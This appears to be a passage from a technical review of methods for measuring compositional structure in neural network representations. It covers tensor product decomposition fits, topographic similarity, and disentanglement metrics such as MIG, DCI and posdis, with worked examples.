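The same method gave a much weaker result for networks trained on ordinary English. McCoy and colleagues (2018) fitted TPDNs to four publicly available sentence encoders, which each turn a sentence into one vector. InferSent and SPINN were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Skip-thought to predict neighbouring sentences, and the Stanford sentiment model to rate film reviews. SPINN and the sentiment model process sentences along a parse tree. The fillers were words, and the TPDN started from each encoder's word vectors because learning them from scratch had worked poorly. The table gives normalized squared errors, so lower is better.

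| Role scheme | InferSent | Skip-thought | Stanford sentiment model | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Left-to-right | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Right-to-left | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Bidirectional | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Tree | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Ignoring word order increases the error of the fit very little for InferSent and Skip-thought. The two tree-based encoders show more structure, since tree roles reduce the bag-of-words error by more than a third for the sentiment model and more than a quarter for SPINN.

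The researchers trained classifiers on the original sentence vectors and, instead of substitution accuracy, measured how often the classifiers gave the same answer for the fitted vectors. Structured roles had no clear advantage over a bag of words on three of the four tasks. The exception was judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, where the answers for SPINN's original and fitted vectors matched 76% of the time with tree roles and 58% with a bag of words.

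An encoding may contain some information about order, but too little to affect the average error much. To detect such information, McCoy and colleagues wrote sentence equations that should hold only under certain role schemes. For example, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know" if roles are positions counted from the left, but not if they are counted from the right. For all four encoders, the equations predicted by a bag of words held less well than those predicted by any other scheme. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the encoders have a weak notion of structure, which the bag-of-words part of the encoding largely masks. The sorting result suggests that the training task may explain this weakness. The inference task used to train InferSent and SPINN doesn't require much attention to order, since a 2016 model by Parikh and colleagues did well on it while ignoring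 word order.

### Poor fits and learned roles

A poor fit is harder to interpret than a good one. The network may use roles that nobody tried, or another kind of systematic code in which the pairs do not simply add. Or it may have no systematic code, which would also explain why the bidirectional autoencoder made so many mistakes. The 2018 experiments could not distinguish between these possibilities.

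Researchers have proposed several ways to bind fillers to roles besides the tensor product, such as multiplying the two vectors number by number. According to McCoy and colleagues (2026), all the major proposals are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map. A large enough TPDN can therefore fit any of them, but we can't tell from a good fit which one the network uses.

*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) deals with untested roles by letting a network find the roles. The model, ROLE, uses a small recurrent network to assign each input symbol a weighted mixture of up to 50 role vectors. A penalty during training pushes each mixture towards a single role. The rest of the procedure is the same as for a TPDN.

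ROLE was applied to a recurrent network that had learned SCAN, an artificial task in which commands such as "jump opposite left" become sequences of actions, here two left turns and a jump. The network was 98.5% accurate on test commands. Among the six role schemes designed by hand, the neighbour scheme had the highest substitution accuracy, at 44%, and none of the others exceeded 11%. The roles learned by ROLE reached 94.8%, so testing only the hand-designed schemes could have led to the wrong conclusion that the network had no tensor product structure.

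Learned roles could make the test too easy, because ROLE can adjust a word's role to suit the words around it, and with enough freedom it could fit codes that have no simple structure. Two further results reduce this concern. When Soulos and colleagues allowed each word only one of the 50 roles and refitted the other vectors, accuracy was still 92.4%. They also studied the training commands and wrote rules for assigning roles, which gave exactly the same roles as ROLE for 98.7% of the test commands. For example, one role occurs only with "and", and another marks the last word before "after", where "twice" or "thrice" would appear.

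Substitution replaces the whole vector, so it doesn't show whether the decoder responds to the separate parts. Soulos and colleagues tested this by editing the network's own vectors. To change "jump opposite left" into "jump around left", they subtracted the fitted vector for "opposite" in its role and added the one for "around". The decoder should then produce the actions for the new command, which alternate left turns with jumps. They report high accuracy even after several successive edits. This is stronger evidence than a close fit because it shows that the network's behaviour depends on the parts the fit identified.

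Learning the roles did not change the conclusion about the sentence encoders much. For InferSent, the error was only about 7% lower than with a bag of words, and for Skip-thought, the bag of words still had the lower error. But the learned roles reduced the error for the sentiment model by about 40%. Untested roles are therefore a less likely explanation for the InferSent and Skip-thought results, though ROLE may also have failed to find the right ones.

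### Transformers

TPDNs are hard to apply to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because a TPDN fits one vector per input, while a transformer produces a vector for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at every layer. Soulos and colleagues left transformers out for this reason. They mention one earlier attempt, in which Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah used the vector of a single special token in the language model BERT and found that tree roles fitted it better than the other schemes they tried.

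McCoy and colleagues (2026) began with small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. One was a transformer whose decoder received only one of the encoder's vectors, so that vector had to encode the entire list. With bidirectional roles, average substitution accuracy was 0.973 when this transformer reversed lists and above 0.99 for every other combination of network and task. The neighbour scheme did worse than the bidirectional scheme even though it has 729 roles for these lists, compared with 21, so the number of roles does not explain the success.

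For large language models, they used the vector of the full stop after a list or sentence, since it is the first token that can contain information about everything before it. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave it the fitted vectors instead. In all seven models, the decoder did nearly as well with tensor product fits as with the original vectors, or better. For sentences with varied grammar, bidirectional roles did much better than syntactic ones, so these vectors seem to record word order more than grammatical structure.

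Surprisingly, for the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the decoder reconstructed more of these sentences from the fitted vectors (96%) than from the model's own (71%). McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model's code follows the tensor product pattern imperfectly and that the fit removes the noise. That is plausible, but the fit also receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore details that the model's vector has blurred. High substitution accuracy therefore does not mean that the original code was equally regular.

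Zhang and McCoy measured how closely such fits match the vectors for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as roles. The fits accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors from three models designed to produce sentence vectors, and for over 60% in the full-stop vectors of three language models. The gap may exist because language models aren't directly trained to summarize the sentence at the full stop.

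A separately trained decoder can't show what the language model itself uses. McCoy and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the input with tensor product fits at every layer while the model performed six tasks in arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar. They kept the original vectors for the instructions and other fixed text. The most successful role scheme treated each token's vector as a record of that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object". With these roles, average accuracy on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own.

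They also edited parts of the vectors, as Soulos and colleagues had done. Across 31 types of edit, GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. In one type, they changed the 3 in "−2 + 3 × −4" to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. In another, they moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject by changing only its role. Editing just the vectors of the affected word was usually enough to replace a filler but was much less effective for changing a role, which suggests that information about structure is spread over many tokens.

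These results are good evidence that GPT-OSS relies on something close to the proposed structure in these tasks, but they don't show that it uses exactly these roles. A fit can include distinctions that the network doesn't make. For instance, bidirectional roles will perfectly fit a network that uses only left-to-right positions, because the extra information can go unused in the fit. The researchers also supplied the task-specific analysis of each input, which is easy to write for these tasks.

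### Pairs that the fit has never encountered

None of the fits so far rules out a code with a separate, unrelated vector for every filler-role pair. McCoy and colleagues (2026) tested for this by omitting some pairs from the fit's training data. The data might include the letter C in other positions and other letters in third position, but never C in third position. If the network has a regular way of combining letters with positions, the vectors learned for "C" and "third" should also combine correctly for the omitted pair. If each pair has an unrelated vector, the missing one can't be predicted from the others.

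They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose a list contains three pairs that were missing from the fit's training. Even without regular binding, the decoder might place all the other letters correctly and identify the three that remain. A random ordering of those three would then be right 1 time in 6. For n missing pairs, the chance is 1/n!. The baseline is 100% with one missing pair, so only lists with more than one are informative.

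The fits clearly beat the baseline on inputs with more missing pairs in almost every case, including the full-stop vectors of all seven language models. The exceptions were the ordinary transformer trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues also tested the method on artificial codes whose structure they knew, and it succeeded on those with regular binding and failed on those without. The fits needed an extra penalty during training to generalize well, so a failure could come from the fitting procedure rather than the network.

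This result is the most direct evidence that networks bind fillers to roles in a regular way, because a table of unrelated vectors could not produce it. However, these pairs were withheld only from the fit, not from the networks' training. The test therefore shows a regularity in codes the networks had already learned, not how they would encode a new pair.

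## What does topographic similarity measure?

Topographic similarity (topsim) is the rank correlation between distances among inputs and distances among their representations, so it is high when similar inputs have similar representations. Unlike tree reconstruction error and tensor product fits, it doesn't need a rule for combining parts or a search for the part codes that suit that rule. Peters and colleagues, who surveyed 181 publications on emergent language, describe it as widely used in the field.

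### From language evolution to neural networks

The idea comes from research on how human languages acquire their structure. In *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*, Brighton and Kirby (2006) give the example of "large olive pike" and "large olive tench", which share part of their form and therefore part of their meaning. They argue that in much of language, similar meanings tend to map to similar signals, and they call a mapping with this property topographic. They treat compositionality as a matter of degree.

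In Brighton and Kirby's simulation, meanings and signals are both points in a square. Each learner memorizes a sample of meaning-signal pairs from the previous learner. To express a new meaning, it extrapolates from the three closest meanings in its memory, and its output becomes the data for the next learner. The first language is random, but over hundreds of generations neighbouring meanings come to have neighbouring signals. Brighton and Kirby acknowledge that the learners' method favours this outcome, since it assumes that neighbouring meanings have similar signals.

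Brighton and Kirby drew these mappings without computing a correlation. Later papers usually credit them with the score, but *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) lists a 2003 study by Smith and colleagues among those that used it, so the score may be older than Brighton and Kirby's paper.

Peters and colleagues credit *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) with first applying topsim to emergent languages. A speaker network described one of 463 everyday concepts, such as "cat" or "sofa", and a listener network had to pick it out from five candidates. The speaker received each concept as a list of 573 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has a tail.

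### The procedure

The researcher chooses one distance for inputs, d_in, and another for representations, d_rep, and computes both for every pair of inputs. The score is the Spearman correlation, ρ, between the two lists:

topsim = ρ(d_in(x_i, x_j), d_rep(f(x_i), f(x_j))) over all pairs i < j

Spearman correlation replaces each distance with its rank within its own list, gives tied distances their average rank, and then correlates the ranks. Only the order of the distances matters, so multiplying every vector by 10 leaves the score unchanged. The highest possible score is 1.

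When inputs are lists of attributes, a common choice for d_in is Hamming distance, the number of attributes on which two inputs differ. For messages, most researchers use edit (Levenshtein) distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one message into the other. For vectors, cosine and Euclidean distance are common.

A set of n inputs forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows quickly. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, studied a game with a million possible objects, which form about 500 billion pairs. They computed topsim on random samples of 1,000 objects and averaged the results.

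Lazaridou and colleagues compared messages by edit distance and concepts by the cosine similarity of their attribute lists. Topsim was 0.13 when messages could have at most two symbols, 0.16 with a limit of five and 0.26 with a limit of ten. The language that scored 0.26 was only partly regular. The messages for 32% of the mammals began with the same two symbols, and those for 36% of the vehicles began with another two.

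Neuroscientists use almost the same calculation in representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed. The researcher computes the similarity between every pair of items in each of two systems, such as a brain region and a computer model, and correlates the two lists. The systems can have different numbers of dimensions because the calculation uses only the similarities within each. Lazaridou and colleagues also used this method to compare a speaker's internal vectors for images with a listener's. In the layers closest to the message, the correlation was between 0.62 and 0.85 when the pair communicated successfully, and 0.15 when communication failed. Topsim differs mainly in that one of the two systems is a description of the inputs.

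### A regular code that scores 0.87

The only assumption behind topographic similarity is that inputs with shared parts have nearby codes under the chosen distances. A code can break this assumption even if it follows a simple rule without exception.

Suppose a network encodes colour with three letters and shape with one. Red is "aaa", blue is "bbb", circle is "x" and square is "y". Combining each colour with each shape gives four pictures, which form six pairs.

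| Pair | Messages | Attributes that differ | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | aaax, aaay | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | bbbx, bbby | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue circle | aaax, bbbx | 1 | 3 |
| red square, blue square | aaay, bbby | 1 | 3 |
| red circle, blue square | aaax, bbby | 2 | 4 |
| red square, blue circle | aaay, bbbx | 2 | 4 |

In the attribute column, the four pairs with a distance of 1 share rank 2.5, and the other two share rank 5.5. The edit distances have ranks 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, with two pairs at each. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 12/√(12 × 16), or about 0.87.

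The code scores below 1 because Hamming distance counts a change of colour and a change of shape equally, while edit distance counts three edits for colour and one for shape. The score would be 1 if colour had one letter, or if the researcher counted "aaa" against "bbb" as a single difference. But counting that way requires knowing where each piece of a message begins and ends, and topsim is appealing partly because it can be computed without this knowledge.

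The loss can be much larger in a realistic game. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, had two language models develop a code while only their prompts changed, not their weights. Each object was a string of four letters with eight possible values each, and each message had twelve symbols from an alphabet of two. A perfectly regular code, which gives each letter its own block of three symbols, has a topsim of only 0.497 because changing one letter can change the message by one to three edits. Anand and colleagues therefore report scores as a fraction of the perfect code's score on the same objects. One of the models' codes had a topsim of 0.472, which is 95% of the perfect code's score.

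In the second game, objects had three letters with six values each, and messages had eight symbols, too few to give each letter its own block. The successful pairs treated the letters as digits of a number in base 6 and wrote that number in binary. This code follows an exact rule, but neighbouring objects can have very different messages. Changing the last digit of 331 to 2 raises the number from 127 to 128, which changes the message from 01111111 to 10000000. Even a perfect version of the code has a topsim of only 0.183. A low topsim therefore doesn't show that a code lacks a rule, and raw scores from different games are not comparable.

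### Irregular codes with perfect scores

The opposite error is also possible. Compare two codes for the same four pictures:

| Picture | Regular code | Partly irregular code |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | ax | axp |
| red square | ay | ayq |
| blue circle | bx | bxr |
| blue square | by | bys |

The regular code joins a colour letter and a shape letter in a fixed order. The other code adds a third letter that is different for every picture and follows no rule. Someone who knew its first three messages could predict that the fourth begins with "by" but not that it ends in "s". Both codes have a topsim of 1, because the third letter adds one edit to every distance between messages and doesn't change how the distances rank. The partly irregular code therefore scores higher than the fully regular "aaax" code from the previous example. Longer endings of this kind wouldn't lower the score, even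 if they made up most of the message.

Edit distance causes this problem because it counts the changes between two messages without showing which symbols changed or whether the same change of meaning always produces the same change of form. The correlation then uses only the order of those counts.

*Information Structure in Mappings* points out that synonyms and free word order, both features of human language, can lower topsim because they give similar meanings dissimilar signals. If a speaker may put colour and shape in either order, a red circle might be "ax", a red square "ya" and a blue square "by". The message "ax" is two edits away from each of the others, although the red circle shares a colour with the red square and nothing with the blue square.

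Words that express two attributes at once cause a similar problem. A single ending on a Latin noun, for example, marks both case and number. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) proposes a variant called fused topsim, which merges two attributes into one, computes topsim for every possible pair, and keeps the highest score. The variant corrects for one kind of mismatch between the distances and the code, but the researcher has to anticipate that mismatch.

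Unlike tree reconstruction error, topsim can't give a perfect score to a network that sends the same message for everything, because the correlation is then undefined. A code that records colour and ignores shape (a, a, b, b for the four pictures) scores 0.5. Lazaridou and colleagues observed a more extreme case in a game with images. The speaker used only five messages, which sorted the objects perfectly by colour, and the listener picked the right image out of two about 90% of the time. Topsim was 0.06, presumably in large part because the distance between scenes also depended on shape, location and floor colour.

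### Inputs without an agreed distance

Researchers can count the differences between two lists of attributes, but they have no agreed way to measure the distance between two photographs. Comparing pixels works poorly because moving an object slightly can change many pixels without changing what the picture shows. Lazaridou and colleagues avoided the problem by generating their images from known attributes and measuring distances between the attributes.

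Rita and colleagues computed topsim with two different distances between photographs, for networks that exchanged messages about celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset. The first was the cosine distance between the photographs' feature vectors, which came from a pretrained vision network. The second was the proportion of labelled attributes on which two photographs differ. They used edit distance between messages in both cases. For speakers and listeners trained together in the usual way on two samples of the photographs, topsim was 0.28 and 0.32 with feature vectors but only 0.13 and 0.15 with attributes.

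The higher scores used image features, which were the speaker's input, so they measure the extent to which similar inputs received similar messages. The lower scores measure how closely the messages followed attributes that people had labelled, which is closer to compositionality. But the labels may leave out whatever the networks were communicating about, so a low score on them is weak evidence that the messages have no structure.

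### Testing a score against chance

A standard significance test for correlations assumes independent observations, but pairs of inputs are not independent because each input appears in n − 1 of them. Researchers therefore use a permutation test, shuffling the messages among the inputs and recomputing topsim many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that score at least as high as the real code.

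The four messages in the "aaax" example can be assigned to the four pictures in 24 ways. Eight assignments score 0.87, eight score 0 and eight score −0.87. A score of 0.87 therefore has a p-value of 8/24, or one third, so even a fully regular code for four pictures can't be statistically significant.

With thousands of inputs, almost any score can be statistically significant. Lazaridou and colleagues report p < 0.01 for all their correlations, including one of 0.006 in a game with 3,000 training images. That correlation is far too small to indicate a compositional code, even if it differs from zero. Lazaridou and colleagues themselves say that the messages did not reflect the objects' attributes.

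The test also can't show that structure arose from learning to communicate. When Lazaridou and colleagues examined messages from untrained networks, the listener did no better than chance, but similar objects still tended to have somewhat similar messages. They suggest that neural networks naturally give similar outputs for similar inputs. An untrained network is therefore a stricter baseline than shuffled messages for claims that training produced the structure.

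### Recent uses

Some recent studies use topsim to support or check other analyses. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) introduces a method for finding patterns in messages about images. The paper treats a high topsim as a sign that the messages depend on the images' attributes, so the method should find something meaningful. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) reports topsim alongside statistics on the recurring units of form and meaning that an algorithm extracts from messages.

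Researchers have also used topsim to shape a language. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single language model played both roles and topsim partly determined which vocabularies survived from one generation to the next. A high final score in such an experiment is partly a product of the selection, so it is weaker evidence that the language became compositional by itself.

*Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) simulates learning over generations, as Brighton and Kirby did, but represents meanings and signals as strings of bits. For each bit of the meaning, it finds the signal bit most informative about it and measures how much uncertainty remains, rather than comparing distances. Unlike edit distance, this calculation depends on which part of the signal carries which part of the meaning.

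## What do disentanglement scores count as compositional?

Disentanglement scores are high when each part of a representation, such as one coordinate of a vector or one symbol of a message, carries information about a single factor of variation. A factor of variation is a property that differs between inputs, such as colour or shape. Topographic similarity, by contrast, depends on how far apart two messages are, whichever symbols differ between them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* that the definition of disentanglement is open to debate, and researchers have turned the idea into several formulas.

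### Scores for vectors

Most of these formulas use entropy and mutual information. The entropy of a factor v is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(v) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

A colour that is red or blue with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. With four equally likely colours, the entropy is 2 bits. The mutual information between a coordinate z and the factor v is the amount by which knowing z reduces that uncertainty:

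I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v | z)

It is zero if z and v are independent, and it equals H(v) if z determines v.

Chen and colleagues use these quantities to define the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, the researcher finds the coordinate that is most informative about it and subtracts the information in the second most informative coordinate. With K factors,

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_first; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k)] / H(v_k)

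Here z_first and z_second are the two most informative coordinates for the factor v_k. A MIG of 1 means that each factor has one coordinate that determines it, and no other coordinate carries any information about it. When coordinates are continuous, the researcher has to estimate the mutual information. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) estimates it from the vectors of 10,000 inputs by sorting the values of each coordinate into 20 bins.

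Eastwood and Williams proposed an alternative in 2018, called DCI after its three parts: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The researcher trains a probe to predict every factor from the whole vector and records how heavily the prediction of factor j relies on coordinate i. This number is the importance R_ij. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) set out the calculation in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. For each coordinate, the importances become shares that add up to 1, and the entropy of the shares shows how widely they spread over the d factors:

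D_i = 1 − H(shares of coordinate i) / log₂ d

D_i is 1 if the probe uses coordinate i for only one factor and 0 if it uses it equally for all of them. The disentanglement score is the average of D_i, with more weight on coordinates that the probe relies on more. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor, and is highest when the probe relies on a single coordinate to predict that factor. Informativeness is how accurately the probe predicts the factors.

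### Scores for messages

Chaabouni and colleagues adapted MIG to emergent languages with two ways of combining symbols in mind. In "yellow triangle", the first slot is for colours and the second for shapes. In "dogs and cats", the order makes no difference, because each word refers to the same animals wherever it occurs.

Positional disentanglement (posdis) measures the first strategy. Let s_j be the symbol in position j of a message of length L, and let a_first and a_second be the two attributes that s_j is most informative about. Then

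posdis = (1/L) Σ_j [I(s_j; a_first) − I(s_j; a_second)] / H(s_j)

Positions that always hold the same symbol have zero entropy, so Chaabouni and colleagues ignore them. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) measures the second strategy. It replaces s_j with n_j, the number of times that the j-th symbol of the vocabulary occurs in the message, and averages over the V symbols of the vocabulary:

bosdis = (1/V) Σ_j [I(n_j; a_first) − I(n_j; a_second)] / H(n_j)

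One of their emergent languages, with a posdis of 0.70, shows what an intermediate score can mean. It used three symbols to describe two attributes with 100 values each. The third symbol was mostly about the first attribute and the second symbol mostly about the second attribute, while the first symbol carried some information about both. When the researchers kept only the third symbol and shuffled the others across messages, Receiver still identified the first attribute 89% of the time. With only the second symbol kept, it identified the second attribute 68% of the time. The first symbol was almost useless by itself, but Receiver needed it to resolve the remaining ambiguities and get either attribute right every time.

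Context independence has a different origin. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, had a speaker tell a listener what to do in a small grid world, such as collecting two yellow blocks and bringing them to a drop zone. They wanted to know whether a symbol keeps its meaning in different contexts, which they argue implies compositionality under a mild assumption. In the form that *gComm* (2021) gives, the researcher first finds the symbol m_c that most strongly indicates each concept c, meaning the symbol with the highest p(c | m). The score is then

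CI = (1/|C|) Σ_c p(m_c | c) · p(c | m_c)

where |C| is the number of concepts. It is high if each concept has its own symbol, the speaker uses that symbol whenever the concept is present, and the symbol indicates nothing else. Bogin and colleagues match symbols with concepts using IBM Model 1, an algorithm from machine translation that works out which words in two languages correspond. Korbak and colleagues define the probabilities more simply, by how often a symbol and a concept occur together.

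### The strategy behind each score

The table applies the four formulas to six small codes for a red circle, a red triangle, a blue circle and a blue triangle, in that order. All four pictures are equally common. MIG treats each position as a coordinate, and context independence uses the simpler probabilities.

| Code | Messages | MIG | posdis | bosdis | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slot per attribute | ko, kb, xo, xb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
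| Two slots per attribute | kkoo, kkbb, xxoo, xxbb | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same letters in both slots | aa, ab, ba, bb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Random order | ko or ok, kb or bk, xo or ox, xb or bx | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two words for red | ko or go, kb or gb, xo, xb | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| One letter per picture | pz, qz, rz, sz | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Posdis is high when each slot always encodes the same attribute, even if the same letter means "red" in one slot and "circle" in another. Bosdis is high when letters keep their meaning wherever they occur, so the random-order code gets a perfect score. Chaabouni and colleagues found a similar contrast in miniature languages they built by hand. One with fixed slots had a posdis of 1 and a bosdis of 0.42, while one with varying symbol order had a posdis of 0.43 and a bosdis of 1.

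MIG and posdis look similar, but MIG compares coordinates for each factor, whereas posdis compares attributes for each position. MIG therefore penalizes a code for storing the same information twice, as "kkoo" does, while posdis does not. Chen and colleagues intended this penalty, because they consider a second coordinate unnecessary if the first already determines the factor.

The last code in the table is a more serious problem for MIG. It gives each picture its own arbitrary letter, followed by a "z" that never changes, so no part of the message stands for red or for circle. MIG is still 1, because the first position determines both attributes and the second reveals nothing about either. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that this can happen in trained networks. On a simple dataset of reaching movements, MIG became large when one coordinate held the information about every factor, and the researchers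 had to exclude such cases.

DCI gives a separate score for each of the two comparisons. For "kkoo", disentanglement is 1 and completeness is 0.5 if the probe relies equally on both copies. For the code with one letter per picture, disentanglement is 0 and completeness is 1. Disentanglement is therefore the more relevant score for questions about compositionality.

The arbitrary code also scores above zero on context independence. The letter "p" indicates red with certainty, but only half of the red pictures have it, so red contributes 0.5. On a grid of n colours by n shapes, an arbitrary code of this kind would score 1/n. A context independence of 0.5 is therefore no better than an arbitrary code's score on a 2 × 2 grid, but well above the 0.1 it would score on a 10 × 10 grid.

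Korbak and colleagues point out that context independence penalizes synonyms. The table shows that posdis and bosdis also penalize them. The choice between "k" and "g" increases the entropy of the first symbol without revealing anything about the picture, and posdis divides by that entropy, so the score falls. MIG divides by the entropy of the factor, so synonyms don't affect it.

A posdis of exactly 1 guarantees additive composition. Each position then depends on a single attribute, so the message is a sum of one vector per attribute, as in "kkoo", and tree reconstruction error with addition is 0. But posdis can be 1 even when the message leaves out an attribute, such as when a network sends only "k" for red and "x" for blue, whatever the shape.

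### Rotating a code

A code can also be perfectly additive and get the lowest possible disentanglement score. Let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be 1 for circle and −1 for triangle, with c and s independent and each value equally likely. One network stores c and s on separate axes. Another produces the same four vectors, rotated by 45 degrees.

| Picture | Separate axes | Rotated by 45 degrees |
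|---|---|---|
| red circle | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| red triangle | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| blue circle | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| blue triangle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

When colour and shape are on separate axes, the first coordinate carries 1 bit about colour and the second carries none. The reverse is true of shape, so MIG is 1.

In the rotated code, the first coordinate is 0 for half of the pictures, the red circle and the blue triangle, so a value of 0 gives no information about colour. For the other half, its value determines the colour. On average it carries 0.5 bit of information about colour, and likewise 0.5 bit about shape. The second coordinate also carries 0.5 bit about each. The gap between the coordinates is zero for both factors, so MIG is 0.

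The rotated vectors are still exact sums of a colour vector and a shape vector. Red is (0.71, 0.71), blue is (−0.71, −0.71), circle is (−0.71, 0.71) and triangle is (0.71, −0.71). So tree reconstruction error with addition is 0 for both codes. Rotation also preserves Euclidean distances, so topographic similarity with that distance is 1 for both.

A much smaller turn of 10 degrees also reduces MIG to 0, even though the first coordinate still mostly follows colour. Each coordinate now has a different value for each of the four pictures, so either one reveals both colour and shape. A turn of 1 degree would have the same effect if we could measure mutual information exactly. With 20 equal bins, however, values that differ only slightly fall into the same bin, and MIG returns to 1. How much a slight misalignment lowers MIG therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the values.

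### Should alignment with the axes count?

Chen and colleagues deliberately penalize rotated codes. In their view, a truly disentangled model has only one coordinate related to each factor, and they criticize an earlier score for failing to detect misalignment. Alignment matters partly because people often inspect networks one unit at a time. Chen and colleagues do this with a network that generates faces, changing a single coordinate and looking at what changes in the picture. In the rotated code, no single coordinate would change colour without also changing shape. Alignment also matters if a later component reads, edits or switches off individual units.

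Rotating the code makes no difference if the next step is a linear layer, which computes weighted sums of the coordinates and can compensate for any rotation by changing its weights. Adding the two rotated coordinates and dividing by 1.41 gives c exactly, so a classifier can recover colour from the rotated code as easily as from the original.

Joshi and colleagues describe the issue in terms of what a researcher hopes to recover. Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning method will find the true factors up to their order and scale, so each factor gets its own axis. Others guarantee only that it will find them up to an invertible linear map, which can mix the factors together. An axis-aligned score is the wrong test of the weaker guarantee because it penalizes a method for mixing the factors, which the guarantee allows.

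Montague's condition does not require alignment either, and the rotated code meets it. A low MIG is therefore poor evidence that a vector code lacks compositional structure.

The argument is weaker for messages, because a listener receives separate symbols and can't simply take weighted sums of them. Korbak and colleagues tested a discrete version of the rotation, in which colours and shapes are numbered and one symbol encodes the difference between the two numbers while the other encodes their sum. Posdis, bosdis and context independence all gave this code low scores, while tree reconstruction error with fitted matrices rated it as highly compositional. But a receiver network trained on some of the messages also did poorly on the rest, so the low scores may reflect a real difficulty for the listener.

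### Testing the scores on known codes

The examples so far had independent attributes and little or no noise. Joshi and colleagues tested how scores for vectors change when these conditions fail. They generated the factors themselves and turned them into representations with known formulas instead of training networks, so any wrong score was due to the metric. Most tests used 1,000 samples and five factors, averaged over five random seeds. All the factors were continuous, so the numbers don't apply directly to posdis or bosdis.

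One study concentrated on DCI disentanglement, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R². MCC pairs each factor with a different coordinate, choosing the pairs with the highest average correlation strength, and reports that average. R² is the share of the variation in the factors that a regression can predict from the whole representation. Of the 62 papers it reviewed from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden factors, 25 relied on MCC, nine used R², two used DCI and none used MIG.

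Correlated factors can make disentanglement scores too high or too low. Suppose that 90% of red things are circles and 90% of blue things are triangles, with red and blue equally common. The code "ko, kb, xo, xb" still has one slot per attribute, but MIG and posdis both fall from 1 to 0.47 because the colour symbol now carries 0.53 bit of information about shape. Joshi and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with five or more factors, each on its own axis. MIG fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99.

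MCC has the opposite problem, since it can be too high for representations that mix factors. If a coordinate contains one factor plus half of another, its correlation with the first is 0.89 when the factors are independent. This rises to 0.99 when the factors have a correlation of 0.9, because strongly correlated factors resemble their mixtures. In the simulations, MCC rose as high as 0.97 for representations that mixed the factors. DCI disentanglement did not give such representations high scores, but it fell almost to zero under even moderate mixing, which makes a rotated code hard to distinguish from one that has lost the information.

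Redundant factors are harder to handle. In an electrical circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so a representation that contains current and resistance loses no information by leaving out voltage. None of the metrics accounted for this. R² and DCI could detect redundancy only when a single other factor determined the missing one.

MCC does not detect the loss of independent factors. It stayed at 1 when a representation kept only one of them, because it scores only the factor-coordinate pairs it can form. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement has the same weakness, since a missing factor is not predicted by any coordinate and so has no weight in the average. Their results are not entirely consistent, because they report a perfect score with nine of ten factors lost but also describe a simulation in which the score declined steadily as factors disappeared. R² fell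 roughly in proportion to the number of factors lost.

Two further tests used more coordinates than factors. The first used distributed codes, in which several coordinates jointly encode one factor, as the sine and cosine of an angle together determine the angle. MCC dropped from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though the factors remained fully recoverable, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. DCI disentanglement failed on the second test, which used overcomplete codes in which every coordinate mixed all the factors. Its score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although every coordinate still mixed all the factors.

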